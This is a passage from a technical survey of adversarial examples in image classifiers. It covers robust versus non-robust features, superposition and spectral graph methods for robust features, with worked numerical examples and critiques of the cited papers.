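When Ilyas and colleagues generated the fixed-target images by attacking a robust network instead, the new network labeled only 5.8% of test photographs correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class in the list. Evidently, the attack had failed to add non-robust features that predicted the target, and the new network had learned from the features people see.

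The experiments also suggest that an attack on one network often fools another because both have learned similar non-robust features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on the original test set, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

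The paper's title overstates its argument. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and they point to perturbations constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that fool one network but contain nothing a new network can learn from.

### Two Gaussian clouds and the attacker's norm

Ilyas and colleagues use a problem with two Gaussian classes of the same shape to explain why a predictive feature can be easy to reverse. Two dimensions are enough to show the idea. Let the class means be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let both classes have variance 2 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. The attacker can move a point by an ℓ₂ distance of 1.

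A linear classifier projects each point onto a direction at angle θ to the first axis and checks the sign. For a point of the positive class, the projection has mean cos θ + sin θ and standard deviation s = √(2cos²θ + 0.2sin²θ). The attacker can lower the projection by exactly 1. With Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a given value,

standard accuracy = Φ( (cos θ + sin θ) / s )

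robust accuracy = Φ( (cos θ + sin θ − 1) / s )

| Direction | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correlation with the label | Correlation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (second coordinate only) | 98.7% | 50.0% | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| 84° (most accurate) | 99.0% | 58.0% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 63° (most robust) | 96.2% | 67.6% | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 45° (line through the means) | 91.1% | 65.4% | 0.80 | 0.24 |

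The most accurate direction relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, where the clouds are narrow and hardly overlap. But the class means are no farther apart in that coordinate than in the first, so an attacker needs no larger a perturbation to move a point from one mean to the other. Turning the direction to 63° lowers standard accuracy by nearly three points and raises robust accuracy by almost ten.

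The last two columns apply the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues and show that robustness can be a matter of degree. The second coordinate lies exactly on the border between the categories, and any attacker with a limit above 1 would make it non-robust in the strict sense. Correlation is also an imperfect proxy for accuracy, since the 45° direction keeps slightly more correlation under attack than the 63° direction but classifies fewer attacked points correctly.

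Ilyas and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. For the attacker, a step of length 1 is the same size in every direction. The most accurate classifier uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a step relative to the spread of the data. By this measure, the same step covers 0.71 standard deviations along the first coordinate and 2.24 along the second. Non-robust features lie along directions in which a small step for the attacker is large relative to the data's spread.

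They prove a version of this for a learner that fits a Gaussian to each class. The attacker tries to make each point look unlikely for its class, and pays a price for the size of the perturbation, set by a constant C. With d coordinates whose variances are σᵢ², the attack raises the loss by

Σᵢ ( 1 + 1/(Cσᵢ² − 1) )² − d

With C = 10, the increase is 3.11 when the variances are 2 and 0.2, but only 0.42 when both are 1.1, which keeps their total the same. For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal and the two distances are therefore proportional. The theorem measures how atypical of its own class an attacker can make a point look. Because the class means do not appear in the formula, moving two classes far apart would leave this measure of vulnerability unchanged, even though no small perturbation could then cause a misclassification.

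A further theorem, for a slightly simplified version of the problem and small attacks, describes what robust training learns. It finds the true means but replaces each variance σ² by a larger one:

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √( σ²/λ + σ⁴/4 )

The number λ falls as the attack grows. At λ = 5, the variances of 2 and 0.2 become 2.38 and 0.52, and the direction of the classifier turns from 84° to about 78°. The classifier relies less on the narrow coordinate, as if that coordinate were noisier than it is. In the example, this also brings the classifier's direction closer to the line through the class means, at 45°. Ilyas and colleagues prove the same effect for the worst choice of means, and offer it as a reason why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

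Non-robust features can exist without an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas et al. describe a different distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that is not robust. The existence of non-robust features in photographs therefore does not settle the dispute between Tsipras et al. and Yang et al.

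### Whether non-robust features help outside supervised learning

A network can learn to rely on an invisible pattern that correlates with the label, even if the pattern means nothing. For example, if someone stamped a small mark on every picture of a dog, a classifier would learn the mark. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed a stricter standard that counts a feature as useful only if several quite different ways of learning can use it.

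They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the method of Ilyas and colleagues, using supervised networks as the filters. On each version they trained four networks. One learned from labels, and the others learned without them by recognising altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in missing patches (masked image modelling), or removing noise (a diffusion model). They then trained a linear classifier to predict the class from each network's features. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from natural images to get a relative usefulness, and took the lowest of the four values as the final score.

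On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. Supervised learning alone shows no such gap on CIFAR-10, where networks trained on robust features are 85.4% accurate and those trained on non-robust features are 82.3% accurate. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred easily between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks that had learned in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

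This narrows the original claim without refuting it. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and a pattern can correlate with the label whether or not a diffusion model picks it up. Training with the three label-free methods also does little to reward representing a faint pattern, since it hardly helps to fill in a patch or remove noise. Their failure may show only that these objectives reward other things. The results do challenge the suggestion that non-robust features are as much a part of the image as a tail or an ear, and differ only in being invisible to people.

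Li and colleagues also doubted the robust dataset. A network trained on it with ordinary supervised learning kept an accuracy of 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. When they trained networks with all four training methods, the least robust kept 0.23%. They inferred that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. The supervised result looks less damaging given that a full ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 has an ℓ₂ length of about 0.87, well beyond the limits of 0.25 and 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. At an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5, Li and colleagues measured 18.93% under AutoAttack, not far below the original 21.85% under PGD. So the robust dataset does give some robustness to small perturbations, but much less than adversarial training does.

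### Non-robust features as fragments of robust ones

Suppose a network recognises dogs partly by the texture of the nose. A small perturbation could erase this texture or add it to an image of a cat, and the perturbation by itself would look like noise. The feature would be non-robust, even though it would respond to part of something people also use to recognise dogs. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) called such features entangled with robust ones, and set out to distinguish them from features that respond to accidental regularities in a dataset.

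Their test combines the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on attacked images labeled with the attack's target class, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would do no better than chance.

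On CIFAR-10, a network trained with random targets scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on the rebuilt test images, depending on how robust the filter was, which is about twice the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained with fixed targets scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, although any reliance on visible features should push its score below chance. Scores exceeded chance by more on a nine-class version of ImageNet (where chance is 11.1%). They were 24.3% to 31.4% with random targets and 21.8% to 24.4% with fixed ones.

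However, the networks may have scored above chance because the rebuilding procedure left some non-robust patterns in the images, which the networks then recognised. Springer and colleagues can reply that if no one can rebuild a dog's robust features without its non-robust ones, the two are entangled in the sense they mean. The experiment cannot show whether the features are deeply connected or the procedure is imperfect. In either case, most of what these networks had learned did not help with the rebuilt images. The CIFAR-10 network with random targets scored 46.8% on ordinary test photographs, twice its score on the rebuilt ones.

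Springer and colleagues also found that slightly robust networks share more features with ordinary networks than ordinary networks share with each other. An ordinary classifier labelled 79.9% of test images correctly when the filter was a network trained at an ℓ₂ limit of 1/16, but only 58.3% when it was another ordinary network. As they predicted, attacks computed on slightly robust networks also transferred better. The improvement was especially large for attacks that aim at a particular wrong class, which mostly failed to transfer from an ordinary network. It seems that ordinary networks often learn different fragments from among several equally predictive ones, while a little adversarial training favours fragments that most networks use.

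### Attacks that exploit a single network's flaws

Nakkiran's perturbations show that an attack need not involve any feature that networks share. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) called such attacks adversarial bugs and asked how common they are. They trained four more copies of the network under attack, with the same recipe but different random starting weights, and compared the copies' average output for an image before and after the attack. They divided this difference by the typical difference in output between natural images of the two classes to get a score. A score near 1 means that the attack changed the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means that the attack barely changed their output, so it probably exploited a flaw specific to the original network.

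The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The attacks used PGD with 100 steps and an ℓ∞ limit. A dash marks settings that Crawford and colleagues did not report.

| ε | Ordinary network | Trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
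| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

On an ordinary network, most of the weakest attacks are bugs, but almost none are at the usual limit of 8/255, where the account of Ilyas and colleagues seems to cover nearly every successful attack. PGD may exaggerate this shift because it keeps strengthening the target class after the label has changed. With a larger ε, it can therefore add shared features to an image that a bug had already pushed over the boundary. Attacks on the adversarially trained network succeed much less often at 8/255, but more than a third of the successful ones look like bugs.

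Two checks support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues made attacked images designed to fool one network but not the other copies, then trained new networks on these images, labelled with the attack's target classes. The new networks scored 11.3% on ordinary test photographs when the targets were random and 7.8% when they were fixed, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained on images from a normal attack. This confirms Nakkiran's finding. Crawford and colleagues also applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to attacked images. After these changes, 95.1% of the images from a normal attack kept the target label, while 85.7% of those that fooled only one network went back to their original class.

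Sharpness-aware minimisation gives further evidence that blind spots and fragile features are separate weaknesses. This training method looks for weights where small changes hardly raise the loss, and it evidently repaired only the blind spots. It sharply reduced the share of bugs and raised accuracy at ε = 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at about 0.013 on average in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

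Crawford and colleagues also applied the scores to a robust dataset of the kind Li and colleagues had criticised. A network trained on it had 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. If the data lacked non-robust features, the successful attacks should have been bugs, but only 9.6% of them scored below 0.10. When they used this network as a filter to rebuild the images again, the results looked like those from an ordinary network. They concluded that the robust dataset still contains non-robust features and that ordinary training learns them again. On this reading, robustness was lost because the data was not filtered properly, so the loss is little evidence about whether vulnerability has a source outside the data.

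These conclusions depend on treating whatever the five networks share as a property of the data. But networks with the same architecture and training recipe could also share flaws unrelated to the photographs. The retraining check makes this less likely for the typical attack. Still, Crawford and colleagues accept that bugs and features lie on a continuum and that their assumption will fail for some architectures and datasets.

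### More features than dimensions

Another explanation is that adversarial vulnerability comes from how a network stores its features. A layer with m outputs can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more than m features by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others.

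A tiny network with four classes and two hidden units shows how an attacker can profit. The inputs x₁ to x₄ measure the evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network stores x₁ − x₃ in one unit and x₂ − x₄ in the other, and scores the four classes as

x₁ − x₃,  x₂ − x₄,  x₃ − x₁,  x₄ − x₂

This works well as long as few classes have evidence at the same time. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2), the first two scores are 0.4 and 0.3, and the network correctly chooses class 1. Suppose an attacker changes every value by 0.04, giving (0.56, 0.54, 0.24, 0.16). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the scores are now 0.32 and 0.38, so the network chooses class 2. Half of the change in the difference between the scores came from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which is irrelevant to the choice between 1 and 2. With four hidden units, the network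 could have used the evidence for each class as its score, and no perturbation that left the correct answer unchanged would have made it choose the wrong class.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more vulnerable to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but was cautious about extending this result to practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggested that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained toy networks to reconstruct 100 features after compressing them into 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. The rise was interrupted only where pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension.

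Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of active features, and found that these rebuilt the outputs of robust networks better than those of ordinary ones. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. Superposition predicts both results, but the outputs of a network that had discarded its non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, might also be easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to vary superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

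Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more modest claim: superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not necessary for them. They trained linear networks on a larger version of the four-class problem, and counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same. To move the decision from class j to class k, the best ℓ₂ perturbation is proportional to

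Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W maps the inputs to the hidden units, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions that score the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, where 1 would be a perfect match. The agreement alone proves little, because in a linear network the formula is just the gradient that PGD follows. The evidence for superposition lies in the content of these perturbations, which change the inputs of unrelated classes in proportion to their overlap. Attacks also transferred between networks in 5% of cases when their features were arranged differently, and in up to 98% when the arrangements were alike.

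This last result helps reconcile superposition with the relabelling experiment. If networks trained on similar data overlap their features in similar ways, a perturbation that exploits the overlap in one network can carry information that another network can use. Gorton and Lewis offer a similar explanation, but neither they nor Stevinson and colleagues derive the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues measured.

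Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two accounts directly. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and labelled the weak ones non-robust in advance. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tried, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them. This fits the idea that robust networks have less superposition because they have fewer features to store. However, his settings made the result almost inevitable, because a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, while the attacker's limit, one tenth of the average length of an input, is roughly 0.9 to 1.4. The network also had no labels to predict, so the weak features are weak signals in a reconstruction task, not non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues defined them.

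## Robust features from the neighbourhood graph of a dataset

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) defines robust features without labels or a trained network, whereas the accounts so far have used one or both. Garg, Sharan and colleagues looked for functions of the input that vary a good deal across a dataset but hardly change when an attacker moves the data slightly. They found candidates in the eigenvectors of a graph that joins nearby points. A robust classifier has to resist attacks and also predict labels, and they hoped that the first problem would be easier to understand on its own. The first problem also limits what classifiers can achieve, because a dataset on which every varying function is fragile cannot have a robust classifier.

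### Features that vary but resist small moves

Let X be a dataset of n points. A feature F gives each point a number, so F(X) is a list of n numbers. The attacker may move every point by up to ε, under any chosen measure of distance, which produces a new dataset X′. Garg and colleagues call F (ε, δ) robust for X if every such X′ satisfies

‖F(X) − F(X′)‖ ≤ δ

where the bars stand for the ℓ₂ length. A constant feature would pass this test trivially. They therefore also require the squared deviations of the n values from their mean to add up to 1. A feature that splits 100 points into two equal groups, for example, gives them the values 0.1 and −0.1.

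Their second definition covers single inputs. A function f is (ε, δ, γ) robust if, for a randomly drawn input x, the probability that some perturbation of size ε changes f(x) by δ or more is at most γ. If f is a classifier that outputs 0 or 1 and δ is 1, an attack can lower its accuracy by at most γ.

### The graph Laplacian and its second eigenvector

To construct a feature, Garg and colleagues choose a threshold T and join every two points that are at most T apart. The graph Laplacian L is an n by n matrix that describes the result. Its diagonal holds each point's number of neighbours, and its other entries are −1 for joined pairs and 0 for all others. For any list of values v,

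vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over the joined pairs

A constant list makes this sum zero, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, the smallest possible. Among all lists with mean 0 and Euclidean norm 1, the second eigenvector v₂ gives the smallest value of this sum, which is the second eigenvalue, λ₂. The feature is F(X) = v₂.

This minimisation resembles the search for a robust feature, whose value must change little when an attacker moves a point. The second eigenvector takes similar values at neighbouring points, as far as the required variance allows. The resemblance is incomplete because the sum compares only data points, while an attacker can move an image to where there are no data points.

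A small example is a graph of six points in two triangles, with one extra edge joining the triangles. The second eigenvector gives the points of one triangle the values 0.46, 0.46 and 0.26, and those of the other −0.26, −0.46 and −0.46. The extra edge joins the points with values 0.26 and −0.26 and adds 0.27 to the sum of squared differences across edges. The edges inside the triangles add another 0.17, so λ₂ is 0.44. If the values were equal within each triangle, at 0.41 and −0.41, the sum would be 0.67. The eigenvector still separates the two triangles, but it gives the two points joined by the extra edge closer values than they would have in that case.

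### How far an attacker can move the feature

If each of two points moves by at most ε, the distance between them changes by at most 2ε. Pairs closer than T − 2ε therefore stay joined after any attack, and pairs farther apart than T + 2ε stay separate. Let G⁻ be the graph with threshold T − 2ε, and G⁺ the graph with threshold T + 2ε. The graph of X′ contains every edge of G⁻ and has no edge that is missing from G⁺. With λ⁻ and λ⁺ for the eigenvalues of these two graphs, Theorem 1 of Garg and colleagues states that, apart from a possible change of sign in the whole list,

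‖F(X) − F(X′)‖ ≤ 2√2 · √( (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) )

The proof compares everything with G⁻. Let v′ be the second eigenvector of the attacked graph. Extra edges can only add to the sum of squared differences, so the sum for v′ over the edges of G⁻ is at most λ₂(X′), which is at most λ₂⁺. Now split v′ into a component of size α along the second eigenvector of G⁻ and a component of size β at right angles to it. The first contributes α²λ₂⁻ to the sum over G⁻, and the second contributes at least β²λ₃⁻. Hence

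α²λ₂⁻ + β²λ₃⁻ ≤ λ₂⁺

Since α² + β² = 1, β² is at most the fraction under the root in the theorem. When this fraction is small, v′ is close to the second eigenvector of G⁻, at a distance of at most √2 |β|. The same argument holds for the original dataset, so F(X) and F(X′) are at most twice that distance apart.

The denominator, λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻, is the eigengap. When it is small, two different ways of dividing the data are almost equally smooth, and an attacker who adds or removes a few edges can change which one the second eigenvector gives. The eigenvector's sign matters less, because a linear classifier can fit the data equally well with either sign, as long as all the points change sign together.

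Suppose the data form two clusters, with points in the same cluster at most 4ε apart and points in different clusters at least 10ε apart. With T = 6ε, neither G⁻ nor G⁺ has an edge between the clusters. The second eigenvalue of each graph is therefore 0, which makes the bound 0.

When the clusters are closer together, G⁺ can join a single pair of points from different clusters while G⁻ joins none. If each cluster is fully connected and has m points, then λ₂⁻ is 0, λ₃⁻ is m, and λ₂⁺ is the smaller solution of λ² − (m + 2)λ + 2 = 0.

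| Points in each cluster | λ₂⁺ | λ₃⁻ | Bound from Theorem 1 | Largest change that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.438 | 3 | 1.08 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.0385 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

Two unit vectors can differ by at most √2, or about 1.41, once their signs are matched, so a bound of 1.08 means little. The guarantee is much stronger with 50 points in each cluster. The feature values are then about 0.1 and −0.1, so a total change of 0.08 cannot flip the sign of any value. The extra edge matters much less in this graph because it is one of 2,451 edges, compared with one of seven in the smaller graph.

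The last column is exact because the attacked graph here must be either G⁻ or G⁺. The bound overestimates the change by a factor of four to five for the small clusters and about fifteen for the large ones, so a large bound is poor evidence that the feature is fragile.

Further eigenvectors supply further features, and Theorem 2 covers the first k of them together, up to an invertible linear transformation:

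2√(2k) · √( (λₖ₊₁⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λₖ₊₂⁻ − λ₂⁻) )

This bound is much weaker. Its numerator does not shrink to zero with the perturbation, because λₖ₊₁ is usually larger than λ₂ even when no point has moved. The bound is informative only if the fraction is below one quarter, which requires a large gap between two successive eigenvalues.

### Features for new images

To compute the feature for an image x that was not in the dataset, Garg and colleagues add x to the training set, rebuild the graph, and take the entry for x in the new second eigenvector as f(x). They choose the sign of this eigenvector that agrees best with the second eigenvector of the graph built from the training set alone.

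The equation Lv = λv shows what this number represents. If x has k neighbours, then

f(x) = (sum of the neighbours' values) / (k − λ₂)

When k is much larger than λ₂, the feature is nearly the average of the neighbours' values. A small perturbation affects the feature only if it changes which training images are neighbours of x, and only to the extent that the neighbours gained or lost have different values from the rest.

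Only x moves in this setting, so its distances to the training images change by at most ε. Theorem 3 bounds the change in f(x) by 6√2 times the same kind of square root as before, with G⁻ and G⁺ now differing only in the edges at x. The bound holds for 95% of inputs, with 95% probability over the choice of training set, if the training set is large and its eigengap is usually wide. As written, the proof requires an eigengap of about 2,000. No eigenvalue of a graph with n points exceeds n, so the proof requires at least that many training images.

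This bound is useful only if it is small compared with a typical feature value. The squares of all the entries add up to 1, so with 10,000 training images a typical value is about 0.01, and a bound of 0.1 would be worthless. Tight clusters can give a small enough bound. If the clusters have 5,000 points each and the attack can create only one edge between them, the bound is about 0.0024.

### If any robust feature exists

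Could some other feature be robust where the second eigenvector is not? Theorem 4 limits how far this can happen. Suppose that some function F* is (ε, δ) robust for X. Let G(t) be the graph with threshold t, and d the largest number of neighbours that any point has in G(ε). The second eigenvector of G(2ε/3) is then (ε/6, δ′) robust, up to sign, with

δ′ = δ · √( 8(d + 1) / (λ₃ − λ₂) ), where λ₂ and λ₃ belong to G(ε/3)

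The proof bounds λ₂ using moves available to the attacker. If a set of edges in G(ε) share no endpoints, the attacker can move every point in these pairs to its partner's position, since the two are at most ε apart. F* is robust, so its squared differences over these pairs add up to at most δ². By Vizing's theorem, d + 1 such sets cover all the edges, so the squared differences of F* over the whole graph total at most (d + 1)δ². The second eigenvector minimises this total, so λ₂ of G(ε) is also at most (d + 1)δ². Substituting this bound into Theorem 1 gives the result.

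For two fully connected clusters of 50 points that stay separate at distance ε, d is 49 and the eigengap is 50, so δ′ is 2.83δ. The theorem then guarantees that perturbations of size up to ε/6 move the spectral feature by at most 2.83δ. In this example the feature does not move at all, because no perturbation of that size changes the graph. The theorem also implies that if some perturbation of size ε/6 moves the spectral feature by more than δ′, then no feature is (ε, δ) robust.

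The theorem gives no bound when G(ε/3) has three or more separate pieces, because λ₂ and λ₃ are then both zero. Real images are far too sparse to avoid this. On CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, ε/3 is about 0.01, while Yang and colleagues found that training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart. The graph therefore has at least one piece for each of the ten classes. Reducing it to two pieces would require chains of nearly identical images linking classes such as cats and trucks. Garg and colleagues accept that the theorem would often require an extremely large dataset and is mainly of theoretical interest. One referee in the NeurIPS reviews of *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) likewise called some of the lower bounds vacuous for problems of realistic size.

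### Two concentric spheres

Garg and colleagues also describe a problem on which their method provably succeeds and common methods struggle. It comes from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), which attributes adversarial examples to high-dimensional geometry combined with a small but nonzero error rate. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and R, and the classifier must tell which. The paper argues that the only way to make a classifier much more robust on this dataset is to reduce its error on ordinary test points.

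In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always close to r√2 apart. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives R = 1.3 for the original dataset, so typical distances are 1.41 between inner points, 1.64 between an inner and an outer point, and 1.84 between outer points. An outer point is therefore closer to the inner sphere's training points than to those of its own class, and a nearest-neighbour classifier misclassifies it.

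The spectral method sets ε = (R − 1)/8, or 0.0375, and T = √2 + 2ε, or about 1.49. This threshold connects the inner points to one another and leaves every outer point isolated. An attack that changes distances by at most 0.0375 cannot alter these connections. With N training points on each sphere, the graph has N + 1 separate pieces, and the method uses N + 1 eigenvectors. Garg and colleagues proved that the resulting features send nearly the whole inner sphere to one value and nearly the whole outer sphere to another, with or without an attack. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This result is consistent with the link between error and robustness in *Adversarial Spheres*, because the classifier's ordinary error is also exponentially small.

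The success depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Someone who knows that √2 is the right distance already knows most of the geometry, and could as easily classify each point by its distance from the centre. One of the NeurIPS referees asked whether there was a constructive way to pick the threshold. The guarantee also covers only perturbations up to a quarter of 0.15, the distance that would take a point halfway to the other sphere. The dimension must also be very high. In 500 dimensions, about 11% of pairs of points on the inner sphere are farther apart than the proof allows, and with 1,000 training points on each sphere, the required pattern becomes likely only in several thousand dimensions.

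Nearest-neighbour classification is also robust when the training data cover each class densely enough, and *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives conditions on the density required. Nearest-neighbour classification fails on the spheres because a modest sample in a high-dimensional space is far from dense.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

Garg and colleagues tested the features on 11,000 MNIST images, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They built one graph from all the images, joining any two within an ℓ₂ distance of 9. They used a scaled Laplacian to correct for some images having far more neighbours than others. The second to twenty-first eigenvectors gave each image 20 features, which a linear classifier used to predict the digit. In another version, they joined every pair of images with a weight of exp(−0.1 × distance²), which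 is 0.082 at a distance of 5 and 0.0003 at a distance of 9.

On large perturbations, the classifier with the weighted graph was more accurate than an adversarially trained network with one hidden layer of 200 units. It also did better than the version with a fixed threshold, which discards most of the information about distances.

Garg and colleagues used the network's gradients to compute the attacked images, then tested the spectral classifiers on the same images. The spectral classifiers therefore faced only attacks transferred from a different kind of model. They chose transferred attacks because computing gradients through all the distances and eigenvectors is extremely slow. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might lower their method's accuracy, and that a convolutional network might do better than the small network they used.

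A defence can have gradients that are hard to compute and still not be robust, as Athalye and colleagues showed by breaking such defences. With a fixed threshold, most tiny changes to an image alter no edges, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it is for a defence that rounds colour values. With the weighted graph, an attacker could probably avoid most of the computation by holding the training images' values fixed and treating f(x) as a weighted average of them, which is easy to differentiate. No published attack on the method seems to have tried this, so its robustness to an attacker who targets it is unknown.

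Garg and colleagues also tested whether the bound from Theorem 1 predicts which datasets are hard to defend. They made 45 datasets of 5,000 images, one for each pair of digits, and adversarially trained a small network on each. They then measured the networks' error under ℓ₂ perturbations of size 1 and compared it with the bound. For G⁻ they used the smallest threshold that gave every image a neighbour, and for G⁺ a threshold larger by 2.

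With one outlier removed, the correlation between the bound and the error was 0.52, so the bound accounted for about 27% of the variation between pairs. This is interesting because the bound uses no labels and no network. But pairs of digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, should have a poorly separated graph and a high error rate with or without an attack. The correlation may therefore reflect how hard each pair is to classify in general. One of the NeurIPS referees found the plot of these results unconvincing.

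### Labels, scale and cost

A robust feature can be useless for predicting the label. Suppose that cat and dog photographs fall into two well-separated clusters, indoor and outdoor, each with as many cats as dogs. The second eigenvector separates indoor from outdoor pictures with perfect robustness but carries no information about the animal. Ilyas and colleagues would not count it as a useful feature, because their definition requires correlation with the label. Garg and colleagues concede that their features are not guaranteed to be related to the labels. Digits form clusters that match their labels fairly well. The match is probably much worse for colour photographs, because the distances between them depend heavily on background and lighting. Garg and colleagues reported no test on such images.

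Another referee asked whether robust features always lead to a robust classifier. For a linear classifier with weights w, the score moves by at most the length of w times the distance that the features move. With 10,000 images, a typical feature value is 0.01, so the classifier needs weights of around 100 to produce a score of 1. Those weights enlarge the effect of an attack by the same factor. The classifier's robustness therefore depends on how far the features move relative to their normal spread.

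Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) raised a related objection in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*. Dividing a function by a large constant makes it look more robust, because its output changes less, even though it carries the same information. This objection holds for the definition for single inputs, which does not constrain the spread of f, but not for the definition for datasets, which fixes the variance. Zhu and colleagues proposed a measure based on mutual information, which does not depend on scale.

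The method is also slow. The MNIST graph required computing about 60 million distances, and one for the CIFAR-10 training set would require 1.25 billion. The version for new inputs also requires a new eigenvector calculation for every image it classifies. Garg and colleagues suggest that approximations could avoid computing most of the distances.

### Comparing neighbours before and after a network

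Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *SPADE*, used graphs of this kind to assess a network that someone has already trained. They join each image to its 10 or 20 nearest neighbours, once by distance between the images and once by distance between the network's outputs. An approximate search finds the neighbours in a time that grows only slightly faster than the number of images. The SPADE score is the largest value, over all lists v, of

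Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over the input graph's edges / Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over the output graph's edges

The score is high when the network maps neighbouring images to distant outputs. Suppose six edges of the input graph connect some group of images to the rest, but only one edge of the output graph does. Setting v to 1 inside the group and 0 outside makes the ratio 6, so the score is at least 6.

Cheng and colleagues proved that the score is an upper limit on how much the network can stretch the distance between any two of the images. They measured distance by effective resistance, the electrical resistance between two points if every edge were a one-unit resistor. On CIFAR-10 with 10 neighbours, the score fell from 432 for an ordinary network to 256, 200, 171 and 79 for networks trained against increasingly large perturbations. On MNIST it fell only from 42 to 33, and with fewer than 10 neighbours it put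 the MNIST networks in the wrong order.

The score depends only on the network's outputs for the images in the sample, so two networks that agree on all of those images receive the same score, even if one is easily fooled by small changes to each image. Natural images are much farther apart than an attacker can move them, so a low score indicates smooth behaviour over large distances, which tends to accompany adversarial robustness but does not establish it.

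Cheng and colleagues also scored individual images and used larger training perturbations for the most vulnerable ones. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, this gave 88.46% accuracy under PGD with 20 restarts, against 83.09% when they assigned the larger perturbations at random. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 53.61% with the scores and 51.77% with random assignment. The CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores, because the version that used them also skipped the attack on images that the network already misclassified.

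### Robust low-rank projections

Another way to get robust features without labels is to restrict them to linear projections, which are quick to compute and easy to analyse. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions that preserve as much of the data as possible. In *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019) look for the projection that preserves the most while keeping its sensitivity to perturbations, κ, below a chosen limit. Here κ is the largest ℓ₂ distance that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1 can move a projected point.

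Directions that involve few inputs are the most robust to ℓ∞ perturbations. With four inputs, a perturbation of size ε moves the projection onto (1, 0, 0, 0) by at most ε, but the projection onto (½, ½, ½, ½) by up to 2ε. Finding the best directions exactly is computationally intractable, but Awasthi and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm whose solution is within a constant factor of the best one in both robustness and how much of the data it preserves.

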